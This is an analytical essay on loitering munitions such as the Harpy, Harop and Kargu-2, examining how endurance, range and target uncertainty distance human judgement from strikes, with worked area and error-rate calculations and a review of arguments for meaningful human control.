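# Human judgement and the use of force in long-endurance autonomous strike weapons: the effect of distance in space and time

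## What these weapons are and where the human decision falls

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area, search for a target and crash into it. Israeli companies began developing these weapons in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Later makers produced versions small enough for a soldier to carry in a backpack, and armed forces have since used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Operators can launch one before they have found a target.

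In 2023, Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, argued on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that loitering munitions weaken the human part in decisions to use force. They concluded that these weapons put more distance in space and time between the use of force and people's deliberative judgement, which is a person's weighing of the facts of a particular strike, with the real option of refusing it. Bode and Watts put the endurance of current anti-personnel loitering munitions (how long they can stay in the air after launch) at 15 minutes to six hours, and their range (how far they can operate from the launch point or control station) at 5 to 50 kilometres. They wrote that the precise target is unclear at launch and while the weapon is in the air.

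*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the study behind the blog post, gives the same figures, but only for anti-armour and anti-personnel munitions together, which make up 21 of the 24 models in its catalogue. The other three are designed mainly to find and attack radars, and two of them, the Israeli Harpy and Harop, can stay up longer than any weapon the figures cover. For range, makers often give the reach of the radio link rather than the distance the aircraft can fly. The search area, where the crew sets the weapon to look for targets, is usually smaller than the area the weapon could reach, so endurance and range do not measure it.

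Most manufacturers say that a person monitors the flight over a two-way radio link and must authorise the strike. Bode and Watts accept this as the current standard, so their claim also covers weapons whose operators watch a video feed and give the order themselves. The strength of the claim depends on what those operators decide and when in the flight they decide it.

### One flight, from launch to attack

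Bode and Watts divide a munition's flight into launch, navigation, loitering and attack. Suppose the munition has a camera and a radio link, and its operator must approve the strike.

Before launch, the operator plans the mission on a ground control station, usually a rugged laptop or tablet, and sets a route and a search area. If onboard software is to pick out targets, someone must also have loaded a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle, that the weapon treats as a target. The munition then leaves a canister or a catapult rail, or takes off vertically. By now people have decided whether to launch, where to search and what class of object to look for. They may expect to hit a tank, but they do not know which tank, where it will be or when the weapon will reach it. This is called target uncertainty.

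During navigation, an onboard computer does most of the flying. Steve Gitlin of the American maker AeroVironment said in a 2020 interview quoted by Bode and Watts that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the computer flies the aircraft there. The Polish Warmate can follow a route that the operator has entered, circle an area by itself or fly straight in the direction its camera faces. The operator can redirect the munition as long as the radio link works, but at this stage there is still no particular target to judge.

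In the loitering phase, a person can for the first time in the flight look at a particular object and consider whether to strike it. The munition searches the area with sensors, typically a colour camera and an infrared camera that detects heat and works in darkness. Some models also carry a receiver for radar signals. Either the operator notices an object on the video, or the software matches sensor data to the target profile and proposes an object. Human approval takes place at this point. The term means a person's authorisation of a particular target after the weapon has found it and before it strikes.

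In the attack phase, the munition tracks the object, dives and detonates on impact or, with some warheads, directly above it. Many makers advertise a wave-off, which lets the operator break off a strike already begun, for instance because a civilian has entered the area. Some munitions can then make a second attempt.

A person may therefore decide at four points: when setting the search area, when redirecting the flight, when inspecting and approving the target, and when waving off the attack. Bode and Watts draw this list from the manufacturer's description of the Harop. The first two decisions concern a place and a class of objects, and only the last two concern the specific object the weapon is about to hit. A weapon that can fly for six hours may strike up to six hours after a person chose its search area, but its endurance does not by itself lengthen the time between approval and impact,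 which lasts only as long as the final approach. Bode and Watts also worry that, when approving a target, operators under stress may trust the software uncritically, or may know too little about the situation to doubt the target it proposes.

### Harpy and Harop

Two weapons from the same company, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), show how much turns on that approval.

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air defences. As Bode and Watts describe it, the crew assigns a loitering area, and the weapon flies there by a pre-programmed route or satellite coordinates. Its seeker then searches for radar signals in frequency bands the crew specified beforehand. When a signal matches, the Harpy can home in on the radar and destroy it without human approval. If the radar goes silent, the weapon can break off the attack and return to its circuit, and this too may happen without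 a human order. The people who launched it have decided to destroy enemy radars in a general area over a period of hours, but which radar it attacks, and when, depends on who switches one on.

In its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Its product page adds that a crew can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. The policy institute CEPA says the Harpy can stay over its search area for up to nine hours, and notes that writers often cite it as an example of a fully autonomous weapon. In CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre counted it as the only wide-area loitering search-and-attack weapon then in use. He found this curious, since the technology to build one had existed for decades.

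The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, carries a camera and an infrared sensor. It too flies by itself to a holding area and waits. The operator then directs it towards the target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack, and the weapon tracks the target and dives. IAI has advertised that the operator can choose exactly when to attack and can abort the attack in real time. According to FlightGlobal, a satellite link lets the operator select targets throughout the flight. That report gave the Harop's endurance as six hours, while IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives it as nine.

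Endurance alone does not determine how much human judgement goes into a strike. On these figures, the Harpy and the Harop can stay in the air equally long, and a crew can launch either one without knowing where its target is. A Harop operator then looks at an object and decides whether to strike it, whereas the launch is the last decision anyone needs to make with the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

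The contrast may be less clear in the field than in brochures. In the early 2000s, IAI developed a version of the Harpy with a datalink for remote target selection, and Bode and Watts could not verify when armed forces use either weapon in an autonomous or a manual mode. Some newer weapons combine the two. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a munition with a radar seeker, cameras, one hour of endurance and a range of 100 kilometres. IAI advertises both "automatic search and engagement" and a "man in the loop". Human approval on such a weapon may depend on how the crew sets it up that day.

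Makers also change their descriptions. The Turkish company STM once advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts appeared to say it had attacked fighters in Libya without human supervision, and STM replied that the operator fully performs its missions. Public information about these weapons comes largely from the companies that sell them, and it is better evidence of what a munition can do than of how soldiers use it.

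### When a munition is an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. This definition follows the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and the ICRC reports that many states share it. According to the paper, because sensor readings and a general target profile trigger the strike, the user "does not choose, or even know" its specific target, or its precise time or place. Uncertainty about the target applies to all autonomous weapons, whatever their endurance.

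The amount of uncertainty depends partly on the profile, which, as Bode and Watts point out, can only approximate what the user wants to hit. They allow that it may be reasonable to treat an armoured fighting vehicle as military wherever the weapon finds it, because civilians are unlikely to be using one. The same reasoning fails for a bridge, which becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. It also fails for people, because their legal status depends on circumstances that a sensor may not register, such as whether a fighter has surrendered.

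The Harpy in its autonomous mode fits the ICRC's definition. The Harop, used as IAI describes, does not, because a person selects the target. Asking whether anyone approves the particular target before the strike is more useful here than the familiar "loop" labels, whose definitions vary. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) call a human "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for human input, "on the loop" when a person monitors the machine and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can. Bode and Watts use a finer scale, on which a person who approves a target the system has identified is already "on the loop". A munition that finds a truck and waits for approval therefore gets a different label under each scheme.

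Official terms are not settled either. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. On 5 June 2026, a US presidential memorandum ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to an attack with any of these weapons, whatever label the weapon carries. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the people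 who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm.

The ICRC stresses that these duties fall on the humans who use a weapon, since a weapon cannot comply with the law. A Harop operator can make at least part of the assessment while looking at the target. A crew that launches a Harpy in autonomous mode has to complete the assessment before anyone has found the radar.

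### Distance and target uncertainty are different things

Bode and Watts treat long range, long endurance and an unknown target as parts of one problem. These often occur together in loitering munitions, but other weapons have only one of them, and comparing these weapons helps show what each part contributes to the problem.

An artillery crew may fire an unguided shell at a point 20 kilometres away that they may never see. That distance is well inside the range of 5 to 50 kilometres that Bode and Watts give for loitering munitions. The shell lands within a minute or two, and nobody can call it back. It may miss, and the people nearby may not be the ones the crew expected, but shells that miss still fall around a point that someone chose, for a reason, shortly before impact. A loitering munition may strike far more accurately, but the crew that launched it may have had no idea which object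 it would strike.

A homing missile uses a sensor to help guide it after firing. The radar seeker on the American AIM-120, an air-to-air missile, refines the missile's path towards an enemy aircraft. Such missiles generally cannot be recalled. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes Scharre's comparison with "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The comparison fits because the police have already chosen the suspect. Homing munitions have very little time or space to search, so the seeker has few chances to lock onto something the shooter never considered.

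The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 is the clearest example of a weapon that strikes from far away with little uncertainty about where it will hit. It is a long-range attack drone that can spend hours in the air. In the form that Bode and Watts described in 2023, it flew to coordinates loaded before launch and, according to the analysts they cite, could not hit a moving target. They left it out of their catalogue, partly because it was doubtful whether it counted as a loitering munition. The launching crew knows where it will strike and roughly when, but distance in time can make their judgement about that particular target out of date. They cannot know whether soldiers will have left the building or a family will have moved in before the drone arrives. The drone could possibly receive new coordinates in flight, which would give someone a chance to react.

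With a loitering munition that searches for its target, there may be no such judgement at launch. The crew has chosen an area and a class of objects, and the object the weapon eventually finds may not have been in the area at the time. More endurance gives the crew's knowledge of the area longer to go out of date and lets more objects come within reach of the sensors. Human approval can correct much of this, because a person then makes a new decision about a known object shortly before impact.

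The dispute is therefore sharpest over weapons that combine long endurance, a wide search area and no human approval of each target, as the Harpy can. On a short flight, what the crew knew at launch is more likely to still be true at impact. If the search area is small, the crew may be able to check in advance what is in it. Where an operator approves each target, someone judges the particular strike, and the disagreement is about whether that operator has enough time and information to refuse it.

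## How endurance, range and an unknown target enlarge the area and time of force

A weapon that can fly R kilometres from its launch point in any direction can reach an area of πR² square kilometres. At 5 kilometres, the shortest range that Bode and Watts give for anti-personnel loitering munitions, the area is about 79 square kilometres. At 50 kilometres, the longest, it is about 7,854. A tenfold increase in range therefore enlarges the area a hundredfold. This is why, as Bode and Watts put it, the area where an attack might happen "becomes large".

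### Reachable area and search area

The circle is only as reliable as the range figure used to draw it. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), the data catalogue that accompanies their study, lists the Turkish Kargu-2 with a range of 5 kilometres, or 10 if the user installs an antenna. With the antenna, the same aircraft can reach four times the area, 314 square kilometres instead of 79.

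The catalogue lists the Chinese CH-901 with a range of 15 kilometres and an endurance of two hours. Taking two hours to cover 15 kilometres would mean flying at 7.5 kilometres per hour, which is too slow for a winged aircraft of this kind to stay airborne. The 15 kilometres must therefore reflect some other limit, most likely the radio link. If the CH-901 cruised at 100 kilometres per hour, which is an assumption, it could fly 200 kilometres in two hours, and the area within its reach would grow from 707 to about 125,700 square kilometres. A crew that wants to approve the target has to keep the munition within range of the link, so the smaller area applies. A munition that attacks without human approval does not need the link, so its published range may greatly understate how far away it could strike.

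The number of people and objects exposed to a munition depends on where the crew sets it to search within the area it can reach. A munition with a 50-kilometre range can reach about 7,850 square kilometres. If the crew sets a search area of 4 square kilometres, people elsewhere within range are outside the search as long as the weapon keeps to its settings. If another crew sets a search area of 400 square kilometres for an identical munition, it exposes a hundred times as much ground.

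Within the search area, the munition examines only the ground its sensors pass over. The area it covers is its speed multiplied by the width of the strip its sensors can scan and by the hours it spends searching. At 100 kilometres per hour, with a strip half a kilometre wide, it covers 50 square kilometres in an hour. At that rate, it would need about 94 minutes to cover the whole 5-kilometre circle and 157 hours to cover the 50-kilometre one, but even the Harpy can stay up for only nine hours. A long-range munition therefore leaves most of its reachable area unexamined. The crew may know the pattern it will fly, but not where along the way it will find a match.

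The search area shown on the operator's tablet limits where the weapon looks for a target, but the weapon may strike outside it. Analysts cited by Watts and Bode describe the Israeli Hero-30 as able to lock on to evading targets and pursue them automatically. If a munition is pursuing a vehicle that leaves the search area, only a further setting or an operator's order would stop it from following the vehicle into places that nobody checked. Many munitions also rely on satellite navigation, which, as Bode and Watts note, an enemy can jam or deceive. A munition given a false position may search the wrong area even if its settings are correct.

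These areas cover only where a loitering munition might detonate, not the area it would destroy. It detonates once, in one place. Bode and Watts use "wide area effects" to mean both effects that might occur somewhere within a wide area and those of a high-explosive warhead that directly affects a wide area. Only the first meaning applies here. A small warhead may reduce the harm once the munition has struck, but it does not reduce uncertainty about where the munition will strike.

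### Launch from another aircraft

Makers can extend the range of small munitions without redesigning them by having another aircraft carry them part of the way. The Turkish company STM says that armed drones can launch its Alpagu, and Chinese news outlets report the same of the CH-901. Poland's WB Group has promoted a launch pod that lets uncrewed aircraft carry a version of its Warmate. In 2021 the American company Kratos tested the release of a Switchblade from an uncrewed aircraft in flight. Bode and Watts report that Kratos officials said this extended the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude".

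If the carrier can fly D kilometres before it releases a munition with range R, the reachable area becomes π(D + R)². For a munition with a range of 10 kilometres and a carrier that flies 100 kilometres first, the area grows from 314 to about 38,000 square kilometres, or 121 times the original.

Air launch can also enlarge the area the munition searches. Suppose it has one hour of endurance, flies at 100 kilometres per hour, scans a strip half a kilometre wide and has to search an area 50 kilometres away. Launched from the ground, it spends half an hour getting there and can scan 25 square kilometres in the remaining half hour. If a carrier releases it at the edge of the search area, it can search for the full hour and scan 50 square kilometres. The crew can also set search areas beyond the reach of a munition launched from the ground.

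Bode and Watts argue that air launch could make these weapons more unpredictable and harder to control. The size of this effect depends on when a person decides to release the munition. Once the carrier has arrived, the munition can again reach only the 314 square kilometres around it, and a person who decides then, with a current picture of the ground, is no more uncertain about where it might strike than an infantry crew would be. If the last decision came before the carrier took off, the relevant area is the full 38,000 square kilometres.

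### How the crew's knowledge ages

Suppose a crew sees a person at a known spot just before launch. If that person walks at 5 kilometres per hour, then after t hours they could be anywhere within 5t kilometres of the spot, a circle with an area of π(5t)² square kilometres. After 15 minutes the circle has a radius of 1.25 kilometres and an area of 4.9 square kilometres. After six hours, 24 times as long, the radius is 30 kilometres and the area is 2,827 square kilometres, 576 times as large.

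These are upper bounds. Someone would have to walk in a straight line for six hours without resting to reach the edge of the larger circle, and rivers, walls and front lines would stop many people long before that. But the bounds hold only for people on foot. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in an area of 491 square kilometres after a quarter of an hour.

The crew also has to consider who might have entered the search area by the time the weapon strikes. Suppose the search area is a circle with a radius of 4 kilometres, or about 50 square kilometres, and people walk at 5 kilometres an hour. To rule out anyone walking into it during the next 15 minutes, the crew would have to know about everyone within 5.25 kilometres of its centre, an area of 87 square kilometres. To rule it out for six hours, they would have to know about everyone within 34 kilometres, an area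 of 3,632 square kilometres. A crew might be able to survey the smaller area with a small drone, but the larger one is the size of a province, so a check made before launch cannot establish who will be in the search area near the end of a long flight.

Long endurance makes judgements about bystanders less reliable, and has less effect on the identification of a target such as a radar. The weapon compares its target profile with sensor readings at the moment of attack, so when a Harpy homes in on a radar, the radar is transmitting. But the crew's knowledge of what lies around the radar may be hours old. Watts and Bode list only a radio-frequency seeker among the Harpy's sensors, and this would not detect people sheltering beside the antenna.

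The relevant time is the time since someone last observed the search area, which may be much shorter than the flight. The chief designer of the Russian maker ZALA Aero has claimed that its KUB munition can receive targeting information from other systems, and Russian state media report that troops use reconnaissance drones alongside it. If such a drone is watching the search area, and someone can act on what it shows, the crew's information may be only seconds old after an hour of flight. If enemy jamming cuts the link, that information grows older from the time of the last image received.

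### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a munition attacks without human approval. It flies at 100 kilometres per hour and scans a strip half a kilometre wide, so it covers 50 square kilometres in an hour. The area has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so the munition passes over 100 of them in that hour. The software has a 1% chance of wrongly matching each vehicle to the target profile.

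The chance that the software gets any one vehicle right is 0.99. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

In general, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the error rate per vehicle and N is the number of civilian vehicles the munition examines. N is the product of speed, strip width, search time and vehicle density, so doubling any one of them doubles N. A wider sensor view helps the munition find its target sooner, but the munition also examines more civilian vehicles per kilometre flown.

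The result depends heavily on the error rate. At 0.1% per vehicle, the chance of a false match over the hour falls to about 10%, and at 5% it rises above 99%. Outsiders usually have no real figure for this rate. STM, for instance, advertises automatic target recognition on the Kargu-2, but Watts and Bode found no sign that its technical specifications had been documented. The calculation shows that an error rate measured on single vehicles is a poor guide to the risk of a false match on a flight that passes over many of them, though it cannot show that a particular weapon is dangerous.

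The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors may come in clusters, because low sun or an unfamiliar type of farm truck could confuse the software repeatedly. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% on nine days out of ten and 9.1% on the tenth, which still averages 1%. The chance of a false match on a randomly chosen day drops from 63% to about 19%, but on the bad day it is almost 100%. A commander who has seen the munition perform well for a week may have no warning of the bad day.

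The calculation also assumes that the munition never scans the same ground twice, but a loitering munition circles and may well do so. If it spends the hour scanning 25 square kilometres twice, it sees 50 vehicles two times each. The chance falls to about 39% if the software always classifies a given vehicle the same way, because the second pass then adds no risk, but stays at 63% if each look carries a separate 1% risk. Vehicles that drive into the area between passes raise the chance.

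The example also leaves out genuine targets. A munition that finds a tank first will be used up in striking it and cannot then hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. Suppose that the munition would on average make one false match and recognise one genuine target per hour, and that both turn up at random. The chance of at least one match in the hour is then about 86%. Half of the first matches will be false, so the chance that the munition hits a civilian vehicle is about 43%. With ten genuine targets an hour, it would be about 9%. The risk is greatest where there is no enemy to find, and a crew that doesn't know where the enemy is when it launches is least able to avoid sending the munition to such a place.

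Vehicles are not spread evenly over a landscape. If the same munition's route crosses a town with 100 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the risk reaches 63% in the 72 seconds it takes to scan one square kilometre, whereas in the countryside it took an hour to reach that level.

A false match may not kill anyone, because the vehicle may be empty, the munition may miss, or the warhead may fail. If the munition required human approval, the 63% would be the chance that the software showed the operator at least one wrong target during the hour, and the outcome would depend on whether the operator noticed the mistake.

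Each munition can make only one wrong strike, but a crew can launch several munitions. Watts and Bode describe a Taiwanese trailer that carries up to 12 Chien Hsiang anti-radar munitions, and a 2020 Chinese video of what appeared to be a launcher for 48 munitions resembling the CH-901. Under the original assumptions, a crew that launched 12 of the hypothetical munitions, each over its own 50 square kilometres, could expect seven or eight to strike civilian vehicles.

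### The 2023 catalogue

Watts and Bode's catalogue, published in April 2023, is the main source for figures on real munitions in this debate. It covers 24 models from companies in ten states. Watts and Bode compiled it from makers' brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts, preferring material from makers and defence ministries where they could. Mandarin and Russian speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian weapons. The researchers had not used the weapons or watched any tests, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

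Bode and Watts chose the models to show how the technology was developing. They included models from established Israeli and American makers and from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, as well as models that had seen combat. They left out Iranian models and the weapons of non-state groups, but included some models that never entered service, such as the American Battlehawk. Each model counts once, so a share of the 24 models does not measure a share of the munitions in use. The Battlehawk counts as much as the Kargu-2, of which the Turkish military had ordered at least 500 by June 2020.

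Two counts from this study are widely cited. Bode and Watts wrote on the ICRC's blog that 14 of the 24 models have "anti-personnel target profiles" and that makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. In the study itself, the 14 are the models that can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for strikes on people. That count is based on what the explosion does rather than on target profiles, which describe what the sensors look for. The 14 include the Hero-120 and the Lancet-3, which the catalogue classes as anti-armour weapons. They do not include the Fire Cardinal, which it classes as anti-personnel but for which it has no warhead data.

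Others dropped the distinction when they repeated the number. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, cite the study for the claim that, besides the Kargu-2, Spike Firefly and Rotem L, at least 14 other models have specifications suggesting they can autonomously target individual people. But the 14 already include those three, and a warhead does not enable a weapon to recognise people. A smaller count by Bode and Watts is more relevant to the worked example. They found at least eight models that makers or others appeared to describe as having some form of software to recognise targets or objects, but they could not verify those descriptions.

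The count of 18 is also based on advertising. Rafael, for example, markets the Spike Firefly for urban combat, and UVision promotes the Hero-120 for strikes in "populated urban areas". Such advertisements are good evidence of where makers expect their customers to fight, but not of how often anyone has used these weapons in a town or with what result.

The table gives the range and endurance that Watts and Bode listed for 11 of the models in early 2023. The last two columns, calculated with the formulas above, show the reachable area and the area in which a person walking at 5 kilometres per hour could be by the end of the munition's endurance.

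| Model | Range (km) | Endurance | Reachable area (km²) | Walker's area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagu (Turkey) | 10 | 15 min | 314 | 4.9 |
| Battlehawk (US) | 5 | 30 min | 79 | 20 |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 5, or 10 with antenna | 30 min | 79 or 314 | 20 |
| Hero-30 (Israel) | 10 | 30 min | 314 | 20 |
| Rotem L (Israel) | 10 | 30 min | 314 | 20 |
| KUB (Russia) | 40 | 30 min | 5,027 | 20 |
| Drone40 (Australia) | 20 | 1 h | 1,257 | 79 |
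| CH-901 (China) | 15 | 2 h | 707 | 314 |
| Orbiter 1K (Israel) | 100 | 2.5 h | 31,416 | 491 |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 1,000 | 5 h | 3.1 million | 1,963 |
| Harpy (Israel) | 200 | 9 h | 125,664 | 6,362 |

The first nine rows are anti-personnel models, and they do not quite fit the limits that Bode and Watts gave for such weapons on the blog. The Orbiter 1K's range is twice their maximum of 50 kilometres, so it can reach four times the area. None of the nine can stay in the air for close to six hours, a figure that probably comes from the anti-armour munitions in the study. Half an hour is more realistic for most of these models, and it reduces the walker's area from 2,827 square kilometres to 20.

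Some published endurance figures also describe flights without a warhead, when the munition could not attack. Rafael says replacing the Spike Firefly's warhead with a second battery increases its flying time from 15 to 30 minutes. The Rotem L can fly for 45 minutes with surveillance equipment but 30 with a warhead. In each case, only the shorter figure is relevant to how long people on the ground are exposed to a strike.

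The catalogue's figures are now more than three years old. In 2025, IAI gave the Harop's endurance as nine hours, up from the six in FlightGlobal's earlier report. This would increase the area a walker could reach during the flight from 2,827 to 6,362 square kilometres.

Bode and Watts also write that loitering munitions have been used over wider areas for longer periods. A newer version of the Harpy does have more range and endurance than the original, and STM said in 2019 that it was planning a longer-range Alpagu. But the oldest design in the table stays up the longest, and the Alpagu, which STM first showed in 2017, stays up for the shortest time. Since the early 2010s makers have concentrated on small munitions for infantry and special forces, and have advertised many of them for use in towns. At the speed and strip width of the worked example, a munition would pass 1,250 civilian vehicles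 in 15 minutes over a town with 100 per square kilometre, compared with 900 in nine hours over countryside with two per square kilometre.

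## The case that distance weakens human judgement

The case begins with the duties of the person who decides to use force. In its strongest form it runs in four steps:

1. Judgement about the use of force has to concern a particular strike, in the circumstances in which it will happen.
2. The longer a weapon searches, and the larger its search area, the harder it is to foresee those circumstances at launch.
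3. Someone who cannot foresee them can approve only a category of targets, such as any tank in a given valley before dark.
4. Launching such a weapon therefore involves less judgement than law and morality require, unless a person decides again once the weapon has found something.

The steps in this argument come from a handful of publications, written largely for diplomats and officials debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations. No single author puts the case in exactly these words.

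### Judging a particular strike

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the term "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a publication of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Article 36 asked for such control "over individual attacks" and defended that wording in a background paper for a UN meeting in Geneva (Article 36, 2016).

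The legal argument relies on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the treaty, an object is a military objective only if destroying it would bring a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The advocacy group Article 36 concludes that a person must legally assess the specific objective at that time, and that programming the assessment into the machine beforehand does not fulfil this duty.

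This conclusion would hold even if a munition never mistook a bus for a tank, because nobody would judge whether destroying a particular tank near houses was worth the expected harm. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, that a formula could not make that judgement because civilian harm and military advantage are both hard to quantify and no fixed rate converts one into the other. The ICRC (2026) likewise writes that the rules on attacks "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

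This step is weak because it depends on what counts as one "attack". Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. A commander could therefore describe six hours of searching over 400 square kilometres as one attack, and claim to have judged it. Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together in an area the commander knows, a single decision to strike them all may be reasonable. The further apart they are, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each of them, and at some point a single decision stops being reasonable. Article 36 admits that the law alone does not settle where that point lies.

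Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, tried to prevent this stretching in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the same meeting. They argue that someone must judge each attack at the tactical level, the lowest at which legal judgement applies. A general's approval of a whole operation would not be enough. They add that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. That rule would restrain a reusable armed drone more than a loitering munition, which destroys itself in its first strike. With a loitering munition, the difficulty is that a single launch decision could lead to any one of many different strikes.

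Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it directly endangers anyone in the area who fits the target profile, even if the sensors have not yet detected them. On this reading, a six-hour search is part of the attack, and the crew's assumptions have to hold for all six hours. Others say the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. This makes the attack much shorter, but if a Harpy is in its autonomous mode, no person is making a decision when the attack begins.

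### Why time and area reduce predictability

Article 36 describes predictability as the link between what a commander intends and what is likely to happen. It depends partly on the weapon, but more on how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. A commander therefore needs to know the attack's intended outcome, how the weapon works (including what its target profile will match), and what is in the area, including civilians.

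According to Article 36, this knowledge becomes less reliable during a long operation because people and objects may enter or leave the area unpredictably, and the commander's intentions may change. Suppose a crew launches a munition to stop an armoured column from reaching a bridge. An hour later the column surrenders, or friendly troops capture some of its vehicles and drive them away. The munition may still correctly identify the type of vehicle it was programmed to find, but the commander no longer wants the strike.

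Article 36 says that in environments of equal complexity, greater area and longer operation "necessarily mean reduced control", while Roff and Moyes say only that these factors will "likely" reduce a commander's ability to predict outcomes. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an extra hour over empty desert may add almost nothing to a crew's uncertainty, and Article 36 itself allows that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

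The ICRC (2019) also holds that existing uncertainty about the target, timing and location grows as the environment or the task becomes more complex, or as the weapon gets more freedom of action in time and space.

Both Article 36 and Roff and Moyes argue that commanders' predictions get worse as duration and area increase, but neither tested how much worse they get with each additional hour or square kilometre. Their papers therefore cannot show whether 30 minutes is acceptable and three hours is too long.

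The authors are also less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests. Moyes prepared the Article 36 paper and co-wrote the paper with Roff, and both papers drew on work under the same grant. He also attended the workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC study. Neil Davison of the ICRC co-wrote that study, and he and Moyes both commented on drafts of Bode and Watts's report, which was published in collaboration with Article 36. Their agreement reflects a line of thought that a small group developed together, and each step in it still has to be judged on its own reasoning.

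### From one target to a category

An operator who approves a strike on a vehicle at a crossroads can weigh reasons specific to that vehicle. It may be moving towards friendly troops, or it may have broken down with medics working beside it. A crew that launches an autonomous munition can rely only on general reasons, such as that vehicles of a certain shape are usually military and that few civilians live in the area. The crew cannot take the medics into account, because they may not have arrived yet. The ICRC, in a passage quoted by Bode and Watts, describes this effect of autonomy as "more generalized decision-making in targeting".

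Roff and Moyes expect human judgement to weaken further when targets are dispersed. An autonomous weapon could strike objects that are far apart and have little in common beyond their target class. A commander would then have to gather information about many locations, only one of which might turn out to matter.

Approving a category of target is sometimes adequate, however. Boulanin and colleagues accept that if a target profile covers only things such as naval vessels or incoming missiles, a user may reasonably assume that everything matching it is a lawful target. They require that the assumption stay true while the weapon operates and that the attack be otherwise lawful. Incoming missiles are much alike in the ways that matter to the decision, and nobody is aboard them. The argument that approving a category makes for poor judgement holds only where members of the category differ in ways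 that should affect the decision. Two trucks of the same model may differ in this way if one carries ammunition and the other carries refugees.

### Three losses

Boulanin and colleagues write that autonomous weapons put distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Distance in time is the interval between activation and strike, which they say could last hours or months. Distance in space is uncertainty about where in an area the weapon will strike. Both contribute to distance in understanding, which is the user's ignorance of what the weapon will strike and what will follow. Even on a short flight, software whose workings nobody can explain adds to that ignorance.

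They treat physical remoteness separately. It may raise moral worries of its own, but it does not by itself create target uncertainty.

The most practical loss is the ability to foresee an attack's effects. Someone who cannot tell what a weapon will strike cannot estimate how many civilians will be nearby, or take steps to protect them. This matters to anyone who judges an attack by its results, even if they see nothing wrong in principle with a machine selecting a target.

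A person may also lose the link between intention and consequence. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues tie this connection to moral responsibility, arguing that a person who uses force should be able to give reasons for it and that others should be able to contest those reasons. If a munition kills a particular driver, the crew can explain why they released it over that district, but they may have no reason for killing him in particular. They may also feel less responsible because the machine seems to have made the choice, an effect Boulanin and colleagues call a "moral buffer".

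Finally, distance removes the chance to show restraint or mercy. The law permits some strikes that a decent soldier might refuse, for instance on an exhausted fighter who is walking away from the front without having surrendered. Engineers could program an autonomous weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues argue that this would not restore a person's ability to respond to circumstances nobody had anticipated.

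### A ten-second strike nearby

To see how far these losses depend on distance, suppose a soldier sends an autonomous munition into a street 200 metres away, and ten seconds later it strikes the first vehicle that matches its profile.

How much foresight a soldier loses depends heavily on the time between launch and impact and on the size of the area the weapon covers. A soldier who can see the whole street loses little. A child could still run out from a doorway, or the software could respond to something unexpected, but most of what the soldier knew at launch will still be true at impact.

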